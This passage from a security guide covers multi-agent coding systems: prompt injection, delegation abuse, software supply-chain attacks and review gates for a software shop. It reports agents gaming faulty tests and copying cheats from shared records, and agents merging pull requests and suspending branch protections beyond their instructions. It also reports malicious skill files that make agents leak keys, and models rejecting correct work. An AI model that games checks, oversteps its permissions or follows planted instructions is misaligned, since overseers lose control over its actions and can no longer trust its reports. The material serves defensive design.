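Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Mind Viruses*. They gave one agent in a team of six a belief and the aim of spreading it, while the other five worked on a coding project. A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Harmless beliefs spread more easily; for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents adopted a passion for whales. Beliefs rarely spread when they had to pass through an intermediate agent, as a stranger's instructions would have to in the shop. A short warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all the spread.

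The shop could add such a warning with almost no effort but shouldn't rely on it, because adaptive attacks beat the prompt-based defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

### Delegation that widens authority

ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output. An attacker then takes over one of the purchasing agent's minor tools and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

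An agent's real authority includes everything that other agents will do at its request, so the shop could create a similar problem even with narrow tokens. The triage agent can't change code itself, but if the coding agent does whatever a task says, the triage agent can get code changed by asking.

When an employee delegates to an agent and that agent delegates to a helper, permissions can shrink at each step. The triage agent, however, has few permissions and sends tasks to the coding agent, which has more. To keep the triage agent from gaining authority this way, the shop can extend its rule for employees who delegate to an agent, and allow only actions that both the requester and the coding agent may take.

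Applied strictly, this rule would prevent the shop from fixing any bug that a customer reported, because customers have no permission to change code. Somebody with authority has to grant the missing permission. The shop's owner could decide in advance that any bug report may start an investigation and a proposed fix to the checkout code, since a proposal changes nothing by itself. A change to the login code would need a request from an employee.

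ASD's ACSC and its partners also say that agents shouldn't be able to change their own privileges, and that delegations should expire and leave a record of who granted what. With that record, the shop could trace any proposed change to the employee or standing rule that allowed it.

### Errors that the next agent accepts as fact

False messages can spread between agents without an attacker. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted an error in the first agent's instructions and measured how many agents adopted it. In teams that work in a chain, as the shop's agents do, the error spread from one agent to the next.

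Checks between agents help. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of organising teams of agents. When agents worked separately and nobody checked their results before combining them, the team multiplied errors by 17.2. When a coordinator checked the results, the factor was 4.4, which means that many errors still got through.

Suppose the triage agent misreads the customer's complaint and writes that the discount applies twice only on Canadian orders. The coding agent fixes those orders, the reviewing agent approves the fix because it matches the task, and customers elsewhere still get the double discount. The shop can reduce this risk by having agents pass on evidence as well as conclusions. For example, the coding agent should use the original report to reproduce the fault before it changes anything.

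### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Agents can also pick up bad habits from one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. An agent could honestly submit a correct solution that failed, or report the faulty test. Making the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer it expected, was cheating of the kind researchers call reward hacking.

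When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. The file labelled code "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests, including the faulty test. Among agents that saw a cheat labelled "accepted", 94% cheated.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
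| An accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and an honest teammate's warning | 82% |
| A cheat with no label and the same warning | 20% |

The rows come from four experiments with the same model, so only the large differences between them are informative. Those differences suggest that agents treat a reviewer's acceptance of a cheat as permission to cheat. But a third of agents cheated even after seeing a cheat that, in almost every case, a reviewer had rejected, perhaps because they learned a working method from the code.

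Agents can also start cheating without an example. In the first round, when the shared file was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who didn't receive it.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. Nothing was labelled "accepted". The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The experiments with planted records are better evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating, because Vaid decided which agents saw one. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated,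 so cheating doesn't always spread.

About 80% of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and cheating was the only way to pass every test. Both facts limit how far the results apply to ordinary work. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted.

A software shop can't choose a safe model by its brand. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, gave models examples from an agent that had learned to cheat in training. After ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 84.9% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. But when GPT-5.5 could revise its failed attempts, it cheated in 24.9% of those cases.

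### What agents should see of one another's work

The coding agent has to read the shop's repository, which is a shared record of accepted work. If an earlier change made a test pass without fixing the bug, the next coding agent may copy that approach. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

The shop has more control over rejected work. It could hide rejected code from other agents so they can't copy it, and tell the next agent only why the attempt failed. Vaid hasn't tested whether this stops the spread.

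Starting a new session for each task also seems to help. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had first seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

Hu and colleagues offer a formula for whether cheating grows or dies out as agents learn from earlier submissions that passed the tests. If cheats are still rare, each round multiplies their share by about

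R = kθ / u

Here *k* is the number of earlier submissions an agent sees, θ is the chance that it cheats when exactly one of them is a cheat, and *u* is its chance of passing the tests when it has seen no cheats. If an agent sees five submissions and θ is 10%, R is about 0.6 on easy tasks, where *u* is 80%, and cheating fades. R is 2 on hard tasks, where *u* is 25%, and the share of cheats doubles each round. The formula assumes that agents never cheat without an example, which Vaid's first-round results contradict. Still, the formula gives the shop a reason to show agents fewer past attempts, especially on hard tasks.

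Agents may also find shared spaces that nobody intended. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which OpenAI agents used exploits that other agents had suggested on a message board. The foundation notes that the agents probably found the board because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have spread the behaviour without starting it. There was no evidence that any agent tried to report the others.

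Reports from honest agents could help if they arrive in time. In one of Vaid's experiments with unlabelled work, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two. The shop should therefore give its agents a way to alert an employee before a change is accepted.

### Rules for the shop's handovers

The shop can apply four rules whenever one agent passes work to another.

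**Typed messages.** A typed message has fixed fields, and conventional code checks that each contains a permitted value. This limits what an agent can request, although a permitted value can still be false. The triage agent's message could be limited to a report number, a category from a list and one possible request, "investigate and propose a fix", leaving no field in which to ask for a weaker login check. The coding agent still needs the customer's description, which the shop can attach and label as untrusted. Messages also need a field for warnings, so that an agent that recognises malicious code can't simply report success.

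No agent gains permissions by asking another for help. The program that carries out staged writes can enforce this by checking which files a change affects and who requested it.

Each agent works in its own sandbox and gets its material from the original source where possible. For example, the reviewing agent should fetch the proposed code from the repository and the test results from CI/CD, instead of relying on the coding agent's summary.

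**An agent should not be able to approve its own work through another agent.** Separation of duties fails if the coding agent can choose its reviewer, write the reviewer's instructions or resubmit a change until a reviewer accepts it. Conventional code should start the review, using instructions that an employee wrote. ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest requiring approval from several agents for moderate-risk actions, and from a human as well for high-risk actions. Several approvals add little if the agents read the same misleading task description or see one another's verdicts, so the organization should collect the verdicts separately. Agents that run on the same model may also miss the same flaws.

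In Hu and colleagues' experiments, most of the models acting as reviewers accepted more cheats when they knew that the code had passed its tests. The reviewing agent should therefore give its first opinion on the code before it sees the test results.

| Handover | What the message contains | What the receiver checks | What the sender cannot request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage to coding | Report number, category, fixed request, customer's words marked as untrusted | Whether a test reproduces the fault | A change outside the checkout code |
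| Coding to reviewing | Pull request number and any warnings | The code itself, then the results from CI/CD | A particular reviewer, or another review after three rejections |
| Reviewing to deployment | "Objection" or "no objection" to one exact version | Whether an employee approved that same version | The release of any other version |

Suppose a stranger reports that the discount applies twice because of the login check, and asks the shop to remove the check. The triage agent can't turn this into a request, but the attached description still contains the sentence, which may lead the coding agent to edit the login code. If it does, the staged-write program rejects the change because it affects files outside the checkout.

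The rules don't stop a false claim about the checkout itself. If the stranger writes that the discount should be 20%, the coding agent may write a test for 20% and then write code that passes it. Both the test and the code would look correct to the reviewing agent. The employee who approves pricing changes has to catch this by comparing the change with the shop's actual prices.

### One agent instead of four

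A single agent would avoid all these handovers and might also do the work better. Kim, Gu and colleagues compared single agents and teams in 260 configurations, with the same tools and computing budget. Teams did up to 80.8% better on a financial task that divides easily into parts, but up to 70% worse on planning tasks where each step depends on the last. They tended to do worse when a single agent could already solve more than about 45% of the tasks. This threshold is only a rough guide, because the study's statistical model explained less than 40% of the variation in results.

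Fixing the discount is more like the planning tasks, since the agent can't correct the code before it finds the fault. Anthropic uses several agents for research, where they can search for different information at the same time. The shop has less to gain from using several agents to fix one bug.

The better reason for the shop to use several agents is that it can give them different permissions. A single agent doing all four jobs would have all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, and one successful injection could affect every stage.

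The shop should therefore split work between agents only where this removes a permission from at least one of them. Separating the triage agent from the coding agent makes sense because the triage agent, which reads every stranger's report, then has no access to code. Splitting the coding agent into a planner and a programmer with the same access would add a handover without removing any permissions. Hu and colleagues found that plans from a cheating agent led other models to cheat on up to 40.9% of problems, while plans from an honest agent almost never did.

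The deployment agent is the easiest to remove, since a script can install an approved version. The shop would then have three agents with different permissions, and one fewer agent that could be deceived. Kim, Gu and colleagues measured performance and errors, not resistance to attack, so the security case for this arrangement depends on the permissions it takes away from each agent. If the three agents shared one runner and its tokens, the shop would have the risks of handing work between agents without the benefit of separate permissions.

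## Dependencies, plugins and instruction files

When the coding agent builds the password reset, it will probably use libraries written by people outside the shop, and those libraries use others. The software supply chain is everything from outside that goes into a program or helps to build it, including the services that deliver it. Most of it is packages, which are bundles of reusable code that programmers download from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can publish on either registry, and Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, notes that neither reviews a newcomer's first upload.

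Agents install many packages that no person chose. Bloom Security estimates that they install about 70 packages a month on a typical company machine and nearly 350 on a programmer's, according to *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026). These figures exclude those packages' own dependencies. Bloom sells security products, so it benefits from large numbers, but even a tenth of the programmer figure would be more than one installation every working day.

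Agents also use components that programmers working alone never needed. A skill is a set of written instructions, often with scripts, for a particular kind of job. A plugin bundles skills with other additions, such as settings for an MCP server. In August 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and three other companies published a common plugin format, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026).

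Red Hat (2026) warns that Claude Code plugins run outside any sandbox, with all the user's permissions. One part of a plugin can also start another, so a skill can run a command that starts a script that contacts an MCP server, even though the user agreed only to the installation. If the provider hosts that server, it can change what the server does without the user installing anything. Instruction files such as AGENTS.md are also part of the supply chain, because they steer every session that loads them.

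### How a component becomes harmful

Some components are malicious when they are published. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes two surveys of skills. The security company Snyk found at least one critical problem in about 13.4% of the skills it examined. A later analysis of nearly 100,000 skills confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%. The figures differ partly because Snyk also counted careless mistakes, such as passwords left in a file. But a malicious skill is likely to work once an agent loads it. Yang and colleagues tried 2,826 hostile skill files on two agents, in tests summarised by Daniel Vaughan. The attacks succeeded about 96% of the time on Google's Gemini CLI and 72% to 74% on Qwen Code.

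Other components are harmless when a team approves them and turn malicious later. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* mentions 925 skills, already in use by 134,000 agents, that were vulnerable to this because outsiders could take over the repositories behind them. A review before installation can't catch the change, since the harmful code doesn't exist yet.

Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register the invented name and put malware there, without having to break into anything or contact the victim. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

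### How often models invent package names

In April 2026, Churilov gave five models nearly 40,000 programming questions each, and later checked the package names in their answers against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the names referred to packages that didn't exist when the model gave them. Spracklen and colleagues had asked models from 2023 and 2024 the same questions, and found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. DeepSeek V3.2, the one open model in Churilov's test, had a rate of 4.8%, so the gap between open and commercial models has closed. The lowest rate was almost the same in both studies, at 3.59% in the earlier one and 3.63% in Churilov's.

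None of the five models is among the strongest today. Churilov also didn't test agents that can search a registry before they install a package, and such agents should make fewer of these mistakes.

Few invented names become dangerous. Of 2,282 names, 25 had an owner about six months later, and npm had removed one for malware. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers sometimes register such names to keep attackers away. If new owners picked names at random, about one package mention in 2,000 would lead to a newly registered name (4.5% × 1.1%), but attackers would choose more carefully. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so registering one of them could reach customers of four AI companies.

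Checking that a package exists before installing it protects against an invented name only if nobody has registered that name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested small models that run on a user's own computer, partly with questions designed to provoke mistakes. Half of the package names the models invented already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI.

A malicious package can do damage quickly. Trent recounts that in one of Anthropic's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions that listed a nonexistent Python package and published a malicious package under that name on the real PyPI. It was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it, including a security company's scanner.

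### What each safeguard proves

Several safeguards rely on a hash, a short value that a program calculates from a file's contents. Any change to the file produces a different hash, and with a modern hash function, nobody can practically construct another file with the same hash.

| Safeguard | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Version pin | The project asked for one particular version | Whether the files are the expected ones |
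| Hash pin | The files match those that somebody recorded earlier, if the installer compares them | Whether the recorded files were safe |
| Signature | Somebody with the right key signed these exact files | Whether a thief had the key |
| Provenance record | A build service made the files from a particular repository | Who controls the repository, and whether its code is safe |
| Waiting period | The release has been public for a set time | Whether anybody examined it |
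| Approved mirror | The shop accepted this package and version into its own store | How carefully the shop checked |
| Review of instruction files | A person approved the change | Whether that person foresaw its effect on a model |

The best-known standard for provenance is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). Its first build level requires only that a provenance record exist, so a dishonest publisher could write a false one. The second level requires a hosted build service that signs the record. At the third, the service must also prevent builds from interfering with one another or accessing the signing key. A malicious program can meet all three levels because SLSA rates how software is built, not what it does.

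No safeguard in the table works on an MCP server that its provider runs, since the shop never receives the program. The shop can record a hash of the tool descriptions that the server sends and have the harness stop if they change. The provider could still change what a tool does without changing its description.

### Plugin4Shell

Plugin marketplaces try to prevent a harmless plugin from turning malicious by reviewing one snapshot of its code and pinning the plugin to that snapshot's hash. In September 2026, the security company AIR reported that this protection had failed in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. All four agents requested the pinned snapshot but never checked that they had received it. Anyone who controlled the plugin's repository could deliver different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version. Claude Code and Codex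 also update plugins automatically by default, according to Trent, so the different code could be installed without any action by the user.

The developers had assumed that requesting a snapshot guarantees receiving it. They hadn't included a check that compares the hashes after the download and stops the installation if they differ. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes adding this check as a one-line fix. By 21 September, Anthropic and OpenAI had released fixes, but Microsoft hadn't. Google was retiring Gemini CLI and didn't plan to fix it.

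AIR argues that a marketplace can't fully fix the flaw because the agent itself fetches the code. AIR sells its own marketplace, which it says was unaffected, but the technical point is sound. The attack required control of the plugin's repository, so a company could have protected itself by copying each reviewed plugin into a repository that only its own staff control. *How to secure your organization's agent plugins in Posit Package Manager* (Allen, 2026) describes a commercial product of this type, which serves plugins from a snapshot that the customer chooses.

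Since November, GitHub has let administrators restrict Copilot customisations to plugins, according to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming*. The setting stops employees from adding standalone skills from the internet, but it doesn't verify a plugin's code.

### The npm Trusted Publishing flaw

Anyone who steals a maintainer's publishing token can release malware under a trusted name. Since July 2025, npm has offered Trusted Publishing, which removes the need for long-lived tokens. The maintainer specifies on npm which GitHub repository may publish the package. When an automated build runs there, GitHub gives it a signed statement of identity, which npm exchanges for a credential that lasts only minutes.

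Bloom found that npm recognised the repository only by its name. If the maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could sometimes claim the old name and publish new versions of the package. GitHub's signed statement also contained the repository's permanent number, but npm didn't check it. Zorz (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* that Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages and carried out the whole attack on one of its own packages.

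A release published this way came with a valid provenance record, which was accurate because the files did come from the repository it listed. The mistake was npm's assumption that whoever held the repository's name was still the maintainer. A customer who compared repository names would probably have noticed nothing, since the attacker had taken over the old name, but comparing the permanent numbers would have exposed the switch.

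The flaw could be used only to publish new releases, so a project pinned to an older version was safe until somebody updated it. A waiting period before the update would have helped if somebody had found the malware during it.

GitHub, which owns npm, announced a fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom's report. Unused publishing arrangements now expire after 48 hours, and the first successful release ties the arrangement to the repository's permanent identity. Zorz notes that GitHub didn't say whether this covers arrangements in use before the change. Bloom doesn't know whether anyone exploited the flaw.

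Criminals have obtained valid provenance in other cases. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company CloudSEK traced one campaign to a compromised npm package with valid provenance. *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) reports that Google's threat researchers describe a group that steals tokens from the memory of CI/CD runners and uses them to publish packages that pass automated trust checks. So the shop should reject packages with wrong provenance, but valid provenance alone isn't enough reason to accept a package.

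### The Microsoft Agent Framework releases

On 17 November 2026, somebody uploaded to PyPI two malicious versions of Microsoft's package for building AI agents. Version 1.26.1 appeared at 20:35 UTC and 1.26.2 about half an hour later, and both were gone by about 21:30 (Read, 2026, *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*).

The malware ran whenever Python started on the machine, even if no program used the framework. It collected passwords and tokens from files and running programs, mainly for Microsoft's Azure cloud and for CI/CD services. The second version could also request fresh tokens from GitHub, which some projects can exchange for access to Azure, so a runner with no stored cloud password was still at risk. Limiting what a token could access therefore mattered more than making it expire quickly.

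Anyone who installed the newest version assumed that a release under Microsoft's name came from Microsoft's normal release process. Read points to two signs that it hadn't: Microsoft's repository contained no matching release for 1.26.1, and one of the two files that normally make up a release was missing. A rule that rejects packages without a matching release in the project's repository would have stopped this one. Microsoft still hadn't explained what happened by 22 November, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked*.

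A waiting period of one day would have been enough. Even if everybody waits to install new versions, automated scanners can still find malware in them. Endor Labs' *agent-framework compromised* reports that the company detected both versions within three minutes of publication. Malware that scanners miss could stay undetected for longer than any reasonable delay. Waiting also postpones security fixes, so the shop needs a way for an employee to approve an urgent one early.

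The damage was probably limited. The package has about 41,000 downloads a week, or roughly 220 in an average 55 minutes. The malware sent everything to one address on a free public service, and Read confirmed that the service recorded at most 50 messages. A network allowlist that didn't include this address would have blocked all of the messages.

### Reviewing instruction files as code

Malware in an infected package can alter an agent's settings. Trent describes a family of worms that change Claude Code's settings so that a harmful program starts with each session. Removing the package doesn't undo the change, because the altered file is stored outside it. Google's researchers found criminals hiding files in the project folders that coding assistants use, where programmers are unlikely to notice them.

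A sentence in an instruction file, such as "install missing packages from this address", affects every later session, much as a change to the build script would. Yet teams often treat these files as documentation and approve changes with little review. The shop should require an employee's approval for changes to instruction files, skills, agent settings and the list of plugins. The coding agent should have read-only access to all of these, so that an injection in one session can't add instructions for the next.

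The author of a change shouldn't write the instructions for the agent that reviews it, so the harness should load those instructions from the main code and not from the pull request. The harness should also show hidden text to the employee. Trent reports that a short hidden passage in a skill file has led an agent to send out login keys, and that conventional scanners often miss instructions written in ordinary prose.

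Review covers only files in the repository. A settings file in a programmer's home folder can change without a pull request, so the new sandbox for each job should contain only approved settings.

### The shop's coding agent adds a library

Suppose the coding agent is building the password reset and needs a library that recognises common passwords. The shop keeps an approved package mirror. The shop chose the numbers of days below itself.

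1. The agent tries to install the library. Its sandbox can contact the mirror but no public registry, and the mirror doesn't have the package, so the installation fails.
2. The agent stages a request with the package's name, the version and the reason for wanting it.
3. Conventional code looks up the name. If the model invented it and nobody has registered it, the request ends here. The code sends a warning to an employee if the package is less than 90 days old or its name is one letter away from another package's. More than half of the 104 names that all of Churilov's models invented were that close to a real one.
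4. The code selects the newest release that has been public for at least seven days. It compares the repository's permanent number with the one for earlier releases, and lists every further package that the library needs.
5. An employee approves or refuses the whole set. If the employee approves, the mirror stores the files and records their hashes.
6. The agent installs from the mirror, with installation scripts switched off, and puts the versions and hashes in its pull request. CI/CD calculates the hashes again and stops if any of them differ.

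Most installations repeat earlier ones, and the mirror can supply those without anyone's approval. If every installation required these steps, an employee would face about 16 requests each working day, based on Bloom's figure of 350 a month, and would soon approve them without reading them.

The mirror also helps if an attacker takes control of the agent. Trent describes an intrusion that Mandiant reported in September, in which an attacker hijacked a programmer's AI session and the assistant recommended a malicious package. A worm then spread through about 100 of the company's repositories. In the shop, a recommendation like this would only have produced a request, which an employee could still have approved by mistake.

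The steps can't detect malware that has gone unnoticed for more than seven days. This library would also run in production, where it would receive every new password a customer chose and where the limits on the coding agent don't apply. The shop already has a list of common passwords, and comparing a password with a list takes a few lines of code. The employee should refuse the library and tell the agent to write those lines.

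## Review gates

A review gate is a condition that a change must meet before it proceeds and that its author cannot waive. For the shop's password reset, which includes the check for common passwords, a gate controls whether the pull request can be merged into the main code. A comment that the reset link never expires is only advice if the author can merge the pull request anyway.

GitHub's Copilot agent can advise on pull requests or approve them. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), every Copilot review includes an assessment of whether the change is ready, but this assessment doesn't count towards the approvals that a repository requires. Administrators can let Copilot submit approvals that do count, for all files or only for certain ones, though this option is off by default. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a stricter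 arrangement, in which a team of agents comments on nearly every pull request at the company but can't approve any.

### How a repository enforces a gate

The service that hosts the shop's code can enforce a gate with a protected branch. It refuses to merge anything into that branch until the change meets the branch's rules. For its main code, the shop needs five rules:

- **Required approvals:** someone other than the author has to approve the change.
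- **Named owners:** a file in the repository lists who is responsible for which files, and a change to the login code needs approval from one of its owners.
- **Required checks:** certain tests must pass on the exact version that is about to merge.
- **Fresh approvals:** an approval lapses if the author changes the code afterwards.
- **Restricted settings:** no agent can change these rules.

At Bashi AI, a London startup with three engineers, GitHub cancelled approvals on a quarter of the pull requests merged in under three weeks because the code had changed after approval.

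The tests and the list of owners are files in the repository, so a coding agent that can't make a test pass could delete the test in the same pull request. To prevent this, the shop should name an employee as owner of the list, the required tests and the CI/CD settings.

### A gate that agents could switch off

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a gate at Bashi AI that required each change to have a passing test and an approval from an account other than its author's. The company's agents had no accounts of their own and worked through the engineers' accounts. In the first two weeks of continuous enforcement, all 263 changes merged into the main code, excluding automatic dependency updates, met both conditions. But 71 of them (27%) relied solely on approvals that an agent had submitted through the account of Manji, the technical lead.

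In 57 of those 71 cases, the change also showed signs of an agent's work. GitHub's records show two people checking each other, but perhaps no person read the code. Manji made some of the decisions personally and left others to the agents, and can't reconstruct which.

The company's other problems each had a fairly simple missing safeguard.

| What happened | Missing safeguard |
|---|---|
| An agent suspended the rules for administrators, and agents merged nine pull requests before it restored them | Settings that only people can change |
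| A script merged four changes whose required test had failed or hadn't started, while enforcement was off | A script that reads the required test itself, not a summary |
| An agent merged seven pull requests into unprotected working branches in 58 seconds, six of them before their tests had started | Protection for those branches (the gate on the main code still held) |
| An engineer approved two changes on condition of a further fix, and both merged without it | A formal request for changes, because the gate counts a conditional approval as an approval |

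Written instructions didn't prevent such actions. One agent merged two pull requests after being told only to do research and report back. Giving each agent its own account wouldn't be enough either, because on GitHub any account that can open pull requests can also submit reviews. Manji suggests requiring approval from a named owner and listing only people as owners. The company hadn't yet tried this.

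Nobody knows how common the problem is. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) found an automated account recorded as approver for only 54 merged pull requests, or 0.24% of those it studied. A person had already reviewed the change in 33 of these. But this count misses every agent that uses a person's account.

### What each kind of check catches

A gate is only as good as the checks behind it, and the usual checks find different problems.

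| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Wrong results in situations that somebody thought to test | Everything else, and faults that appear only on some runs |
| Static analysis, which searches code without running it | Known risky patterns | Mistakes in what the code is meant to do |
| Reviewing model | Logical errors, including many that people overlook | Problems that depend on facts it doesn't have |
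| Human reviewer | Changes that nobody wanted, and results that look wrong to someone who knows the business | Details in long changes, especially when tired |

In *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, Kwon (2026) tried several of these checks on the same five files, which control what AI agents may do. A quality-assurance engineer first read the files and listed eight problems. The static analysis tool Semgrep found nothing in the four code files. Another tool, Ruff, flagged one of the eight problems, an error handler so broad that it could hide failures. Reviews by a language model found some of the coding problems but missed three faults in a document, such as a passage that broke off midway.

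The models also reported dozens of problems that the engineer hadn't listed. AI graders that weren't told where each finding came from rejected only 7 to 14 of about 70, though they rated many of the others as minor. So neither the engineer nor the models could have replaced the other on these files.

A reviewing model can also block good work. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test by Mahmud in which twelve current models judged pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but the models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. A gate with a rejection rate at the upper end of that range would block more than half of all good changes, and employees would soon find a way around it.

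These miss rates are much lower than Kwon's because the task was easier. The models only had to decide whether a short design was faulty, whereas Kwon's models had to find particular problems in longer files.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that model judges miss defects when the evidence is outside the material they are given. It also warns that acting on their reports automatically can leave the work worse than it was. A coding agent therefore shouldn't apply every comment from a reviewing agent without rerunning the tests.

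### Do detailed review instructions help?

Kwon compared giving a reviewing model a structured procedure with giving it a short request to find all design and security defects. The procedure covered four areas, including security and maintainability, and told the model to challenge its own findings. Of the engineer's eight problems, the structured review fully identified two, and the short request fully identified none.

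Both reviews had run in the same session, so one could have influenced the other, and the grader knew which was which. The result did not hold when the reviews ran in separate sessions with a blind grader. The structured review then identified 6 of a possible 24, and the short request identified 5.

Kwon then preregistered a larger test. It had 184 runs, two Claude models and 16 known problems, eight of them from files with publicly disclosed security flaws. The table gives the differences in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

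| Comparison | Full or partial identification | Full identification only |
|---|---|---|
| Structured procedure instead of one sentence | −7.3 (−14.6 to −1.0) | −6.3 (−15.6 to +2.1) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 instead of Claude Haiku 5.5 | +5.2 (−2.1 to +13.5) | +16.7 (+7.3 to +26.0) |

The structured procedure did no better than a one-sentence prompt and may have done worse. It was also much longer, at about 54 kilobytes, so the test can't separate the effect of structure from that of length. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) likewise found that elaborate prompts can make models criticise correct code more. The shop would probably gain more from a stronger reviewing model than from a longer procedure, although Kwon tested only one family of models.

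Kwon's procedure was general, so the result isn't evidence against telling a reviewer what a particular change must do. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that without such a specification, a reviewing model can only check the code against itself. The shop's reviewing agent should therefore receive the three requirements an employee wrote for the password reset.

### Reviewers with the same blind spots

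Krentsel and colleagues describe an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent made the store about six times faster, and its version passed every correctness test. But this version no longer saved the values. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program could generate them again when asked.

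Nobody had written down that the store must keep whatever a customer puts in it, because this seemed too obvious to mention. A second agent with the same written requirements and tests could easily approve the program. Krentsel and colleagues argue that reviewers who work from the author's requirements, tests and notes inherit the author's blind spots. Adding reviewers subjects the code to more scrutiny but provides no new evidence about whether the requirements are right. That evidence has to come from people who know what they want, or from running the program under realistic conditions.

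This conclusion rests on argument rather than measurement. A second reviewer can still be useful, and a good one might notice that a database never saves anything. But two checks, like two network barriers, protect much less if they fail for the same reason. If ten bad changes reach two checks that each miss 20% of bad changes, two get through when both checks miss the same ones, compared with an average of 0.4 when their misses are independent.

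| How the second check's misses relate to the first's | Calculation | Bad changes that get through, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.4 |
| It misses 70% of what the first missed | 10 × 0.2 × 0.7 | 1.4 |
| It misses exactly the same ones | 10 × 0.2 × 1 | 2 |

The first check lets two bad changes through. An independent second check would stop 1.6 of them on average. A second check that shares most of the first one's blind spots would stop only 0.6, though it takes the same resources to run.

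*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured this overlap with 150 errors planted in 30 documents and programs that Claude had probably written. Two reviews by the same Claude model, each in a new session, together found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one.

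Song also hid the original request from the other companies' models. This changed their scores by at most three points, so hiding the author's instructions from a reviewer doesn't by itself make it independent.

Clinton says in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Anthropic uses several narrowly focused reviewing agents partly because they "do not share biases and blindspots". A narrow focus probably helps, but Clinton gives no figures on how often these agents miss the same bug. If they all run on Claude, they seem likely to miss some of the same bugs.

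The shop can make its checks more independent by varying the evidence as well as the model. It can hide the employee's tests for the password reset from the coding agent, run the reviewing agent on another company's model, and have an employee try the reset page as a customer would. These checks can still fail together, for example if the employee forgot a requirement, but they have less in common than two agents reading the same pull request.

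### How much agent-written code people review

Several studies draw on AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by coding agents on GitHub. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 of these pull requests, from projects with at least 100 stars, and found no recorded review for 61%. Of those that were reviewed, 59% had reviews only from AI agents, 10% had reviews only from people, and the rest had both. People therefore reviewed about 16% of all the pull requests examined.

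The 16% makes the difference between agents and people look larger than it is. In projects with pull requests from both, people reviewed about 30% of the agents' work and 31% of other people's, so low human review is partly a habit of the projects rather than neglect of agents' work in particular. However, about a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% of those on people's work. Even where no review is recorded, the person who started the agent may have read the code before merging it.

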